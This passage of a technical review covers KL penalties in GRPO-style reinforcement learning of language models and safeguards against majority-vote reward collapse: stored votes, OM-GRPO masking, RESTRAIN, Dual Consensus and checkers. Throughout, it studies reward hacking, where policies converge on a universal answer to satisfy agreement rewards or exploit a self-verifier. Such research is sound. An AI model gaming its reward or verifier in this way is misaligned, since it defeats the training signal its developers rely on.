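*DAPO* reports 50% on AIME 2024 with Qwen2.5-32B, compared with 30% for plain GRPO. The paper gives the accuracy after adding each change in turn, but removing the penalty isn't one of the steps. The largest gain, 8 points, came with *dynamic sampling*, which replaces questions that the policy always or never answers correctly. This suits training without a penalty, because those questions then contribute no gradient.

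Some of the drift may come from GRPO's formula. GRPO divides each response's contribution by its length, so it pushes down each token of a long wrong response less than each token of a short one. Liu, Chen and colleagues removed this division and the division by the standard deviation, and called the result Dr. GRPO. When they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with standard GRPO, responses kept growing even after the reward had nearly levelled off. With Dr. GRPO, the growth slowed and wrong answers became much shorter, which suggests that longer responses don't always reflect better reasoning.

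Their prompt tests are a better argument for letting the policy move away from the original model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five mathematics benchmarks when given only the question, but 0.0% with the prompt format DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. With that format, a penalty toward the original model would keep the policy close to a model that solves almost no problems. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B started at 7.9% with the same format and reached about 40% after training without a penalty.

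### The comparison in Open-Reasoner-Zero

In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the penalty by training a 7-billion-parameter model with a KL term in the loss, with one in the reward, and with neither. The run with neither had the best average accuracy on MATH-500, AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond, and its responses lengthened the most. A Llama model also did better when trained without a KL loss. Hu and colleagues add that both forms of the penalty slowed training and gave developers another setting to tune.

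They used PPO, so the result may not carry over exactly to GRPO. But their setup was a demanding test of stability because neither of the usual limits on drift was active. They used no KL penalty, and PPO's clipping has no effect with only one policy update per batch. Training a 32-billion-parameter model was still stable for 1,200 steps, though the low learning rate and the 8,192 responses in each update probably helped.

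The final model scored 48.1% on AIME 2024, slightly above the 47.0% that DeepSeek reported for the same base model. Its scores on general knowledge tests also rose, from 83.3% to 84.9% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and from 55.1% to 74.4% on the harder MMLU-Pro. Some of the MMLU-Pro gain may come from learning to reason before choosing an answer, but the model clearly kept its general knowledge.

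### Training that failed without a penalty

Liao and colleagues found the opposite with Qwen2-VL, a model that works with images and video. Training easily collapsed with β at zero but was stable with β at just 0.0001, where the 2-billion-parameter model's average score on a test of visual-spatial reasoning rose from 23.3% to 35.4%. They suggest that the need for a penalty may be specific to visual-spatial problems.

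It's surprising that such a small coefficient was enough. Perhaps the penalty matters most when the reward provides no signal. If every rollout in a group fails in the same way, only the penalty can move the policy back. Adam, the usual optimiser, scales each update by the recent size of the gradients, so even a small gradient from the penalty can have an effect if it persists. Liao and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

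An experiment in *Target Policy Optimization* (Kaddour, 2026) gives some support for keeping the penalty. Kaddour trained small Transformers from scratch to output a sequence of symbols in reverse, with a reward only if the whole sequence was right. Excluding groups with equal rewards raised GRPO's error from 6.3% to 29.7%. Those groups carried no information about which responses were better, but the penalty still acted on them.

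In the same study, removing the penalty altogether had an even larger effect:

| Sequence length | Error with penalty | Error without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14.5% | 66.6% |
| 8 | 27.6% | 92.5% |
| 9 | 30.0% | Over 95% |
| 10 | 50.4% | Over 95% |

These figures don't show that a policy should stay near its original model. The networks had no earlier training to preserve, so Kaddour used the policy that had generated the latest rollouts as the reference, with a β of 0.04. The penalty limited how far the policy could move during several updates on one batch. Clipping has the same purpose, but it was on in every run and wasn't enough by itself. A recipe that reuses each batch several times may therefore need this kind of penalty even if it doesn't need a fixed reference model.

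Hong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *APO*, found that whether the penalty helps can change during training. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, another model for images and text, with checked answers. Without a penalty, it learned faster and scored higher on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning with images, for most of the run. Its accuracy then began to fall, while accuracy with the penalty kept rising, so a shorter experiment would have favoured dropping the penalty. The model trained without a penalty also did worse on general benchmarks, and its scores fluctuated more.

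Hong and colleagues responded by weakening the penalty on correct answers to hard questions. If d is the share of rollouts that are wrong, a correct rollout's coefficient becomes

β × (1 − e^(e(d − 1)))

where e is about 2.718. With eight rollouts, the coefficient is 74% of its usual value if four are correct and 29% if only one is. The idea is that a rare correct answer is valuable and the reference model shouldn't hold it back. Combined with a penalty on long wrong answers, the method raised accuracy on MathVista from 57.8% to 66.2%, and the model also improved on two general benchmarks.

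NVIDIA kept the penalty in *Scaling Up RL* for related reasons. It had already adopted techniques from *DAPO* to keep the policy's outputs varied, but found that a KL penalty did this more strongly and more stably. It also credits the penalty with reducing overfitting to spurious reward signals. In reply to the argument that reasoning models naturally diverge from the reference model, NVIDIA says the penalty was still useful in its setting. Its starting model could already reason at length, so it needed to change less than a base model would.

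### Forgetting

A checked reward measures only performance on the training task. If a model trained on mathematics becomes worse at following instructions, the reward doesn't fall, so the penalty could still help preserve other abilities.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that reinforcement learning preserves a model's existing abilities fairly well on its own. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using GRPO without a KL penalty, and compared the results with supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts. Across dozens of runs, GRPO left scores on unrelated benchmarks almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy on the new tasks but lowered the unrelated scores much more.

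They trace the difference to how far each method moves the model. The KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured only on the new task, predicted forgetting well. It accounted for 96% of the variation in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models.

The image experiment shows why reinforcement learning might change a model less than supervised fine-tuning does. A network had to say whether a handwritten digit was even or odd by naming any digit of the same parity. Suppose that for an image of a 4, it initially answers 4 with probability 0.6, 8 with probability 0.1, and an odd digit otherwise. Reinforcement learning only has to remove the odd answers. If it keeps the ratio of 4s to 8s the same, the new policy is 0.36 nats from the original. Supervised fine-tuning on the label 8 would also produce a correct answer, but the policy would end up 2.3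 nats away.

Shenfeld and colleagues call this tendency RL's Razor. Among policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning favours those close to the original. It trains on the policy's own responses, so it mostly changes how often the model does things it already does. The model forgets less because it stays close to the original, not because of reinforcement learning itself. When they used supervised fine-tuning with the correct labels that required the least change, the model forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning.

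In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a KL penalty further protects old abilities by keeping the policy close to the reference model. They trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, using GRPO with a penalty coefficient β of 0.05 and without the penalty. They then measured the gain on that task and the average drop in performance on the others. The trade-off between gain and loss was similar with and without the penalty, except for Llama models trained on instruction following. They conclude that learning from the policy's own responses is the main protection, and that the penalty adds little.

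This conflicts with Hong and colleagues' finding that training without a penalty lowered scores on general benchmarks. The difference may come from the type of model, since theirs processed images as well as text, or from the length of training. Chen and colleagues made only two passes through the data, and a longer run might drift further without a penalty.

### How strong a penalty is worth having

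Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, measured how much a penalty hurt performance and how closely it held the policy to the original model. Their method trains a model to reason in a way the original can follow, by having the model and a frozen copy of the original take turns writing words in each response. For comparison, they trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on competition mathematics with ordinary GRPO and three values of β.

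The table shows the percentage of problems for which at least one of four answers was correct. The last column measures how unlikely the trained model's reasoning is under the original model, so a lower number means the two models are closer.

| Training | Problems solved (%) | Surprise (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no penalty | 55.6 | 0.129 |
| GRPO, β = 0.001 | 55.2 | 0.131 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 50.2 | 0.114 |
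| GRPO, no penalty, stopped at step 120 | 53.1 | 0.114 |
| Tandem training | 54.9 | 0.118 |

A β of 0.001 barely reduced accuracy, but it didn't keep the policy measurably closer to the original. A β of 0.1 kept it closer but reduced accuracy by 5.4 points. The size of that loss is uncertain because each score has a standard error of about two points. Stopping the unpenalised run early gave the same measured surprise as a β of 0.1, with a loss of only 2.4 points.

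A larger KL penalty doesn't always make training more stable. *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (2025) compared penalty coefficients (β) of 0.001 and 0.04. The smaller coefficient scored 0.7 to 2.4 points higher on three of four measures and 0.6 points lower on the fourth. With a β of 0.04, the model spent about 200 steps writing long and often nonsensical responses before it recovered. GRPO's usual KL estimator occasionally produces large corrections, which may have contributed, but the study didn't examine the cause.

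### What developers do

Recipes still differ on whether they use the penalty. Besides those already described, the next table includes *UloRL* (2025), which trains models to write very long responses; *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which applies reinforcement learning directly to many base models; and *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025).

| Recipe | Year | β |
|---|---|---|
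| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 0.001 |
| *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* | 2025 | 0.04 |
| *SimpleRL-Zoo* | 2025 | Penalty included |
| *DAPO* | 2025 | 0 |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 2025 | 0 |
| Hu and colleagues | 2025 | 0 |
| Liao and colleagues | 2025 | 0.0001 |
| *UloRL* | 2025 | 0 |
| *Scaling Up RL* | 2025 | 0.0001 |
| Zhao, Chen and colleagues | 2026 | 0 |
| Kaddour, language-model runs on GSM8K | 2026 | 0.001 |

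The list isn't a representative sample. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* says that most papers include a KL term, and that methods without one rely on clipping, dynamic sampling and changes to the normalisation to keep training stable. This is compatible with Lambert's observation that many reasoning recipes have dropped the penalty, because the survey also covers other kinds of training.

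Some developers change the penalty during training. According to Hong and colleagues, MM-Eureka leaves it out while the model learns general reasoning and adds it in a second stage on specialised data. OThink-MR1 increases it gradually. Both schedules fit the finding that a penalty slows early learning but helps later.

Training libraries make it easy to train with or without the penalty. *DAPO* and *UloRL* used the open-source library verl without a penalty, and Kaddour used it with one in the GSM8K runs. Papers also give different values for the default coefficient. Jiao and colleagues call 0.001, the value from *DeepSeek-R1*, the documented default, while the satellite-imagery study calls 0.04, the value from *DeepSeekMath*, the original one. The second value is 40 times the first, so a reader who knows only that a recipe uses the default penalty has little idea how strongly it restrains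 the policy.

### Whether the case carries over to agreement rewards

The main argument for dropping the KL penalty fails without labels, because it depends on the reward staying correct however far the policy drifts. When the reward comes from a majority vote among the policy's own answers, a policy that answers 1 to every problem gets the maximum reward.

An agreement reward is in some ways even less suited to unrestricted drift than a learned reward model. A reward model is usually fixed during training, so the region where its scores are reliable stays the same, while the reliability of a vote changes with the policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared, for a learned reward model, two ways of relaxing the penalty that in theory lead to the same best policy. One periodically moved the reference model to the current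 policy, and the other kept the original reference and reduced β. Moving the reference worked better, which the paper attributes to keeping the policy near a region where the reward model had proved good.

The argument that the policy needs to drift far from the reference model is also weaker without labels. Learning to reason at length may require large changes, but label-free training gains much of its accuracy by making the policy give its majority answer more often, which can take very little drift. A penalty might therefore hinder useful learning less than it does with labels. The saving in memory and computation is the only argument for dropping the penalty that applies equally without labels.

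The tendency toward nearby solutions described in RL's Razor doesn't reliably stop a policy from giving the same answer to every problem. It should favour sharpening the policy's answers to each problem separately, and it may do so early on, but in several long majority-vote runs the policy still ended up with a universal answer. The experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues compared policies that solved a task and didn't test a reward that can change as the policy changes.

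The difficulty-based penalty in *APO* could become harmful without labels, because the share of rollouts that disagree with the majority would have to replace the share that are wrong. If only two of eight rollouts agree, the formula would reduce the penalty on those two by about half. It would therefore reduce the penalty on majority answers most on the problems where the vote is least reliable.

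Adding a penalty may not solve the problem. In *Where to Look* (2026), optimising the reward made the model worse at moving through a scene to a target viewpoint. The model succeeded 24.8% of the time before training with a single-turn form of GRPO, 15.0% after training with a β of 0.05, and 9.4% with a β of 0.01. The stronger penalty limited the damage but did not prevent it.

The coefficients developers normally use may also be too small to have much effect. In the experiment by Jiao and colleagues, a β of 0.001 didn't keep the policy measurably closer to the original, and majority-vote runs have collapsed with that value and with 0.005. By the earlier estimate, discouraging a universal answer under GRPO takes a β of about 0.26, more than twice the value that lowered Jiao and colleagues' score by 5.4 points.

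A loss of that size would still be acceptable if the penalty reliably prevented a collapse to near-zero accuracy. Early stopping caused a smaller loss in their experiment, but they chose the stopping point using validation scores, which a run without labels doesn't have.

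## Other ways to stop the exploit

Majority-vote training is a feedback loop, because each update changes the answers that go into the next vote. A KL penalty leaves this loop intact but penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model. Other safeguards break the loop at one step, or end training before it does much harm.

### Voting only once

The simplest change is to stop updating the majority vote as the policy changes. Shafayat and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer the training problems in advance and used its majority answer to each one as a fixed label. The policy still produced fresh rollouts at every step. Training was much more stable than when the vote was repeated at each step, and accuracy was comparable.

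With a fixed answer key, a rollout's reward depends only on its own answer, so the policy gains nothing by making its answers agree. If 1 is the stored answer to 2% of the problems, a policy that always answers 1 earns an average reward of 0.02. A chance bias toward 1 can't reinforce itself, because answering 1 more often doesn't change the key.

However, the initial errors remain. If the stored answer to the prime-number problem is 78, then 78 earns the reward for the whole run, even if updates on other problems would have led the policy to 77. The result of a close vote is also permanent. If a problem has two possible answers and the policy initially gives the correct one with probability 0.55, even a majority vote over 64 samples stores the wrong answer about 21% of the time.

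Yu and colleagues compared stored votes with other safeguards, including their own method, RESTRAIN. The table gives average accuracy (%) over six math and science benchmarks. OctoThinker is a Llama model with extra training for reasoning. Language models wrote both the synthetic problems and their reference answers.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base, DAPO | Qwen3-4B-Base, synthetic problems | OctoThinker-8B, DAPO |
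|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0 | 38.0 | 19.2 |
| Reference answers | 51.4 | 53.0 | 39.6 |
| Vote at every step | 42.2 | 41.8 | 30.6 |
| Stored votes | 43.1 | 41.4 | 32.8 |
| Vote, easy problems only | 42.8 | 41.6 | Not tested |
| RESTRAIN | 51.0 | 49.5 | 35.8 |

On DAPO, stored votes improved Qwen3-4B-Base by 5.1 points, compared with 13.4 for reference answers. On the synthetic problems, stored votes did slightly worse than taking a new vote at every step. A fixed answer key can therefore keep training stable without improving the policy much further.

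### Stopping early and choosing problems

Early stopping leaves the training method unchanged but ends the run near peak accuracy. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems with known answers, and measured accuracy on them during training. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on this sample as on the other test sets, so stopping there kept performance close to its best on all of them. With one answer per problem and accuracy near 50%, a sample of 170 has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so it may miss the exact peak but will easily reveal a collapse.

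This method needs some labels, and it can't take the policy beyond the peak, which on DAPO fell well short of the labelled run.

Shafayat and colleagues also tried training only on the third of DAPO that was easiest for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They measured difficulty either by the model's share of correct answers, which requires labels, or by how often it gave its majority answer, which doesn't. With either selection, the model trained for three passes without collapsing and performed about as well as it did when trained with labels on the whole dataset. The agreement reward quickly reached about 0.9, leaving the policy little to gain by becoming more consistent. Qwen3-14B-Base was also stable on these problems.

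Selecting for agreement probably helps in two ways. Yu and colleagues found that the majority answer on DAPO is right much more often when many rollouts agree on it. In Ding's theory, problems the model is already confident about dampen a shared bias instead of amplifying it. The smaller number of problems is unlikely to be the main reason, because a third of DAPO is still about 5,800 problems and Qwen3-1.7B-Base collapsed on random subsets of 512. A run on a random third would have tested this directly, but Shafayat and colleagues don't report one. They note that longer training could still end in collapse.

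In the comparison by Yu and colleagues, training on only the easy problems was hardly better than voting on all problems. It also leaves out the hard problems, which are the most likely to lack labels.

Very small training sets also protect against the exploit, as the earlier runs on 32 and 128 problems showed. He et al. applied this to test-time training by using the 40 AMC 2023 problems as the training set. Accuracy rose and then levelled off on both those problems and AIME 2024.

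Training on test questions can still reduce the variety of a model's answers. Ye and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a majority vote on the questions from five mathematics benchmarks for 30 passes. The average accuracy of a single answer rose from 27.6% to 33.2%, but the share of problems for which at least one of several answers was correct fell from 46.3% to 37.0%. They interpret the fall in the average of these two measures as a sign that the model converged on wrong answers, though the fall came entirely from the second measure.

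### Keeping the reward away from the answer tokens

In August 2026, Ye and colleagues introduced Outcome-Masked GRPO (OM-GRPO), which still rewards agreement but stops the reward from acting directly on the answer. Each step works as follows:

1. Sample eight rollouts for a problem and extract their answers.
2. For every ordered pair of rollouts, show the model both solutions and have it write only a final answer. This adds 56 short answers, making a pool of 64.
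3. Reward each rollout with the share of the pool that matches its answer, plus 1 if its answer is readable.
4. Normalise the rewards as in GRPO.
5. Apply the resulting advantage to every token except those inside the answer box.

The last step is the mask. Each token's contribution to the reward part of the objective is

mₜ × min[ ρₜ A , clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ]

where mₜ is 0 inside the answer box and 1 everywhere else. Suppose a rollout correctly derives 68.4 g, answers 0, and wins the vote. Ordinary GRPO would make the 0 more likely. With the mask, the update makes the derivation more likely instead, so the mismatch between reasoning and answer gets no direct reinforcement.

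The table gives average accuracy (%). The last row covers three competitions published after Qwen2.5-7B, so their problems can't have been in its pretraining data.

| Model and test | Majority vote | OM-GRPO | Ground-truth labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base, nine benchmarks | 32.6 | 35.2 | 35.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, nine benchmarks | 30.9 | 31.2 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, nine benchmarks | 41.4 | 43.3 | 43.9 |
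| Qwen2.5-7B, three recent competitions | 2.2 | 3.3 | 4.2 |

The practical benefit is larger than these differences, because the scores for majority-vote runs that collapsed come from their best checkpoints. After ten passes with Qwen3-14B-Base, validation accuracy was 80.3% with OM-GRPO and 75.1% with the plain majority vote.

On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, adding only the mask to majority voting raised the average from 32.6% to 34.3%. Adding only the paired comparisons, which improve the vote, raised it to 34.2%, but training collapsed again, so the stability comes from the mask. Ye and colleagues also tried letting part of the reward gradient through to the answer tokens. Training stayed stable with a quarter of the gradient, slowly degraded with half, and collapsed quickly with three quarters.

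Most of the extra time comes from the comparisons. A training step took 59.1 seconds, compared with 37.7 for majority voting, and computing rewards accounted for 18.8 of the additional seconds. Peak memory hardly changed. Sampling 64 full rollouts instead of using comparisons took more than three times as long and gave a slightly lower score.

Masking can also help where answers are free text. With an entropy reward on WritingBench, a set of writing tasks, an unmasked model collapsed to answering with three dots. The masked model got worse at first, then recovered. A judge model gave it an average score of 4.04, compared with 3.52 for the unmasked model's last checkpoint before the collapse.

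The mask doesn't correct a wrong majority. If most rollouts count 1 as a prime, the update reinforces the reasoning that does so. The mask also covers only the tokens inside the box, so the policy could learn to write "the answer is 1" just before the box. Ye and colleagues saw no sign that the collapse had moved into the reasoning, since their measure of how consistent the reasoning was within groups stayed at zero, but that measure might miss a single added sentence.

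### Requiring more than a majority

Several methods keep the vote but make it harder for a wrong answer to win. Co-rewarding does this by scoring the rollouts for a question against the majority answer to a paraphrase of that question. *Dual Consensus* (Du, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared it with ordinary majority voting on eight benchmarks. Co-rewarding scored 2.8 points higher with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 0.3 points higher with Qwen3-4B-Base, and the same with Qwen3-8B-Base.

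Co-rewarding depends on paraphrases that keep the question's meaning. Du and colleagues say that a related method, Self-Harmony, often suffers from paraphrases that change the meaning, with catastrophic results. Agreement between paraphrases didn't guarantee stability either, since the output of the model trained with Co-rewarding became increasingly random in the ten-pass runs by Ye and colleagues.

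#### Dual Consensus

Du and colleagues test an answer by disturbing the model instead of the question. They first sample 16 rollouts from the current policy. They then copy the policy and give the copy one gradient step that lowers the probability of tokens it was confident about, using the loss −log(1 − p) for a token of probability p. The altered copy produces another 16 rollouts and is then discarded. The pseudo-label is the answer with the highest harmonic mean of its two shares:

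score(a) = 2 p₀(a) p₁(a) / (p₀(a) + p₁(a))

where p₀ is the answer's share among the original rollouts and p₁ its share among the altered copy's.

Suppose each group has eight rollouts, and in the original group five answer 78 and three answer 77, which is correct. If the altered copy yields 78 twice and 77 four times, 77 scores higher, at 0.43 to 0.36, even though it was the minority answer in the original group. But if the altered copy yields 78 four times and 77 three times, 78 scores higher, at 0.56 to 0.38. An answer missing from either group scores zero.

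The method gives a reward of 1 for the winning answer and 0.5 for the original majority answer, so that a popular answer still gets some reward when another one wins. GRPO's normalisation can cancel the benefit of that partial reward. If the original group contains only those two answers, five rewards of 0.5 and three of 1 produce the same advantages as five of 0 and three of 1.

Dual Consensus averaged 50.9% accuracy over the eight benchmarks with Qwen3-8B-Base, compared with 50.2% for majority voting and 53.5% for labels. On the Llama model, it scored 31.4%, majority voting 27.8% and labels 31.5%. Replacing the harmonic vote with an ordinary majority lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's average over five benchmarks only slightly, from 56.3% to 56.0%. Dual Consensus also adds the altered copy's rollouts to the update only when recent agreement exceeds one half. This rule mattered more,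 since using the rollouts from the start lowered the average to 53.4%.

Du and colleagues' proof that their vote is more accurate than a majority vote assumes that the gradient step suppresses the leading answer when it is wrong. But the loss penalises confident tokens whether or not they lead to a correct answer. Du and colleagues acknowledge that training reinforces a wrong answer when it leads in both groups.

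#### RESTRAIN

RESTRAIN spreads the reward over all the answers in a group. Yu and colleagues compute the GRPO loss once for each distinct answer, treating that answer as correct, and combine the results:

loss for a problem = u × Σⱼ wⱼ × (GRPO loss with answer j as the pseudo-label)

The weight wⱼ grows with the number of votes for answer j. The factor u is smaller for problems the original model answered inconsistently, and it stays fixed during training. If even the most common answer has too few votes, every reward in the group becomes zero and every rollout gets the same negative advantage, so training makes all the group's responses less likely.

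In the group with five answers of 78 and three of 77, setting each weight equal to the answer's share of the votes gives advantages of +0.19 for 78 and −0.32 for 77, compared with +0.77 and −1.29 under a plain vote. The update still favours the wrong answer, but at a quarter of the strength. Weights that favour common answers more strongly would bring the update closer to a plain vote.

With Qwen3-4B-Base, RESTRAIN averaged 51.0% across six benchmarks, close to the 51.4% from training with labels, but the near match depends on one benchmark. On MMLU-STEM, a multiple-choice test of science and mathematics, RESTRAIN scored 80.9% and the labelled run 73.7%. On the other five, RESTRAIN averaged 44.9% and the labelled run 46.9%. RESTRAIN's average on those five is still much higher than the 38.7% from majority voting.

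Differences in evaluation make it hard to rank RESTRAIN against Dual Consensus. Both papers used Qwen3-4B-Base and a version of DAPO with about 14,000 problems, but the untrained model scored 68.0% on MATH-500 in the RESTRAIN paper and 47.4% in the *Dual Consensus* paper. That gap is much larger than the difference between most of the methods.

### Rewarding variety across problems

A universal answer is easy to recognise because it makes the answers to different problems identical. Ding therefore proposes a bonus for variety across each batch. With two possible answers, A and B, the bonus is

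w × H(p̄), where H(p̄) = −p̄ ln p̄ − (1 − p̄) ln(1 − p̄)

Here p̄ is the average probability of A over the problems in the batch, and w is the weight of the bonus. The bonus is largest when the batch is evenly split between A and B. The policy can still become certain about each problem, because the bonus shrinks only when the batch as a whole shifts toward one answer.

The required weight follows from the slope of the single-problem drift. If every problem's leading answer starts with probability p, the bonus dampens the shared bias when

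w > F′ / (4[p(1 − p)]²)

where F′ is the slope of the drift with respect to the log-odds. The threshold is 0.5 when the two answers start out equally likely and about 0.44 when p is 0.62, so any weight above 0.5 is enough. In simulations above the threshold, no run collapsed at any dataset size, and accuracy stayed at the level that sharpening alone would give.

The bonus failed in Ding's small Transformer. The network's answers stayed balanced, but accuracy still fell to chance. The answers came to follow a pattern in the network's internal features that was unrelated to the task. Once the bonus had suppressed the shift toward one answer, the next strongest shared shift replaced it.

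A language model could similarly answer every problem with the number of words in the question. All the rollouts for each problem would then agree, and the answers would vary across the batch, so the model would earn both the agreement reward and a high bonus while solving almost nothing.

### Evidence from outside the vote

All these methods draw their evidence from the model's own answers. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that rewards become easier to exploit as they depend less on independent evidence. For some tasks, such evidence is available without labels, because a solution is much easier to check than to find.

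He et al. review several examples. LADDER trains models to find integrals and checks each proposed answer numerically at sampled points. Absolute Zero has a model create programming problems and runs the code to find the correct outputs. AlphaProof trained on millions of math problems that software had translated into a formal language, where a proof checker such as Lean can verify each step of a proposed proof within seconds.

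An exact checker gives no reward to a universal wrong answer, however often the policy repeats it, and the checker doesn't get worse as the policy changes. But it misses errors outside what it checks. For example, it would accept a valid proof of a mistranslated statement, even though the proof doesn't answer the original question. Many tasks also have no exact checker.

He and colleagues tested a middle course, *self-verification*, in which the model judges its own solutions. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 3, 7 and 9 can make 30 as 3 × 7 + 9. A solution is usually easier to check than to find. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles and tested them on another 1,000. After each solution, they prompted the model again to judge whether the solution was correct, and used its verdict as the reward.

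Both models reached higher accuracy than with an entropy reward. Reward accuracy dropped around step 200, which He and colleagues attribute to the policy trying to exploit the verifier. It then recovered and stayed above 50%, while the share of correct solutions kept rising throughout. In the majority-vote collapses, reward accuracy fell and didn't recover.

A reward accuracy just above 50% is barely better than random verdicts, which would be right half the time. The result also depended on how well the model could follow the verification prompt. Qwen3-1.7B-Base improved with only one of the two prompts. The instruction-tuned version worked with both, and its accuracy rose from above 60% to above 80%.

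He and colleagues class self-verification as an external reward, but the model still judges its own answers. Countdown is a favourable case because each check is simple arithmetic. If the model didn't recognise its own mistake, self-verification would reward the mistake just as a vote would. A model that learned to approve everything would also get the full reward, although that didn't happen in these runs.

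### How these safeguards compare with a KL penalty

The main differences are in what each method holds fixed and how it treats an answer that is wrong but already in the lead.

| Safeguard | What stays fixed | Main extra cost | Effect on a wrong initial majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | The reference model | A second model to store and run | Limits the shift toward it |
| Stored votes | The answer to each problem | Sampling before training | Rewards it throughout |
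| Early stopping | Nothing | A small labelled set | Limits how long training reinforces it |
| Easiest third | The choice of problems | Sampling before training | Removes many such problems |
| OM-GRPO | Nothing | 57% more time per step | Reinforces the reasoning behind it |
| Dual Consensus | Nothing | A second set of rollouts | Sometimes selects another answer |
| RESTRAIN | The weight of each problem | Sampling before training | Weakens the push toward it |
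| Entropy bonus | Nothing | Very little | None |
| Exact checker | The checking rule | Running the checker | Gives it no reward |

Most tests with language models, including those of OM-GRPO and RESTRAIN, used a small KL penalty. Ye and colleagues' main formula for OM-GRPO applies the penalty to every token, but their proof that masking prevents collapse omits it for the answer tokens. This matters because a penalty on those tokens would help keep their probabilities close to the reference model's. Du and colleagues switched the penalty off for Dual Consensus, and Ding's simulations didn't include one.

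Shafayat and colleagues also used a small penalty by default, but they made the unusual choice of subtracting the k3 estimate from the reward. Training collapsed with this placement in tests by Shah and colleagues, so it may have contributed to the near-random text in the DAPO run. It can't be the whole explanation, because the labelled run on DAPO used the same default and kept improving.

None of these studies varied β with the safeguard in place, so it is unclear whether the penalty helped. Stored votes would be the easiest method to test with a stronger penalty, because the reward and the reference model stay fixed. In theory, the policy should then converge to the best policy given by the earlier formula, whether the stored answer is right or wrong.
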